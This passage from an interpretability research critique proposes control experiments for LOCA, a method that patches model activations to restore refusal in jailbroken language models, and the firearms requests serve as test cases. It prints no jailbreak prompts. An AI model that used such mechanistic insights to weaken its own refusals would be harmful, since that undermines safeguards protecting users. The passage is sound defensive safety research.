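| The plain request about firearms | Refusal | Refusal |
| A refused request about an unrelated harm | Usually no refusal | Refusal |
| A harmless request | No refusal | No refusal |

Patches that lower a component need separate treatment. In the firearms example, one patch lowers a feature for requests to write code. A harmless question about cooking would probably also have a low value for that feature, so patching in that value could restore refusal just as well. That would suggest the patch removes something the jailbreak added, which is a specific explanation. The prediction in the last row applies to patches that raise a component, such as the one at "assistant".

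A test by Shih and colleagues on models trained to track a changing state suggests a second experiment. They edited the state inside the model and then varied the next operation. The model usually applied the new operation to the edited state, which it would not have done if the edit had only supplied an answer. With LOCA, one could keep the patched values and the role-play but replace the request about firearms with one about baking bread. The model should answer if it has recovered its judgement of requests, whereas a refusal would mean that the patches produce a refusal whatever the user asks.

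### Controls for a flip

Each control in the table rules out a different alternative explanation. Kumar and Ahuja report none of them for LOCA, although their random token matching is a partial version of the second control.

| Control | What it rules out | Studies that ran something similar |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions, with changes of equal size at the same tokens | Any disturbance of this size would do | Shih and colleagues; Ball and colleagues |
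| Values from an unrelated refused prompt and from a harmless one | The patches carry a general refusal signal, or any plain prompt would do | Shih and colleagues, with steering vectors from other tasks |
| The reverse patch | The model has another route to refusal that the jailbreak also had to block | Dupre la Tour and Mossing, with steering |
| Paraphrases of the jailbreak and the plain request | The flip depends on accidents of wording | Makelov and colleagues, with new names and sentence templates |
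| Unrelated behaviour with the patches in place | The patches damage the model or make it refuse everything | Joad and colleagues, who counted refusals of harmless prompts |

The first control can give different results in different models. Shih and colleagues found that Llama responded selectively to the steering vector for its task, while Qwen also responded to several other structured directions of the same length. Disturbance is a particular concern for LOCA because the flip test checks only one token, and a disturbed model might also begin its response with "I".

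Random directions are also harder to use with LOCA than with steering. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction captures only about 1/64 of the length of the difference between two activations. Copying the reference value along it would barely change anything, so the experimenter has to enlarge the change, which may push the activation further from normal than LOCA's own patch does. A fairer comparison would replace the whole SAE dictionary with the same number of random directions and rerun the search without enlarging the changes. If this search needed about as many patches as the original, the flips would not support the SAE's directions or their labels.

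A local explanation may be correct even if it fails on a substantially different paraphrase of the jailbreak, because that paraphrase may work in another way. But replacing a few words with synonyms shouldn't change why the model complied. If patching the same features no longer restores refusal after such a small change, the original set was probably one of many that happened to cross the threshold for refusal.

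Most of these controls take little computing time. For the 225 Llama jailbreaks at one layer, testing ten random directions, ten unrelated refused requests and ten harmless ones would take 6,750 runs, or a little over two minutes at the 50 runs a second assumed earlier. Repeating the 20-patch search with a random dictionary would take about 26 minutes. The paraphrases need more work, because someone has to confirm that each one keeps the original meaning and that the model still complies with it.
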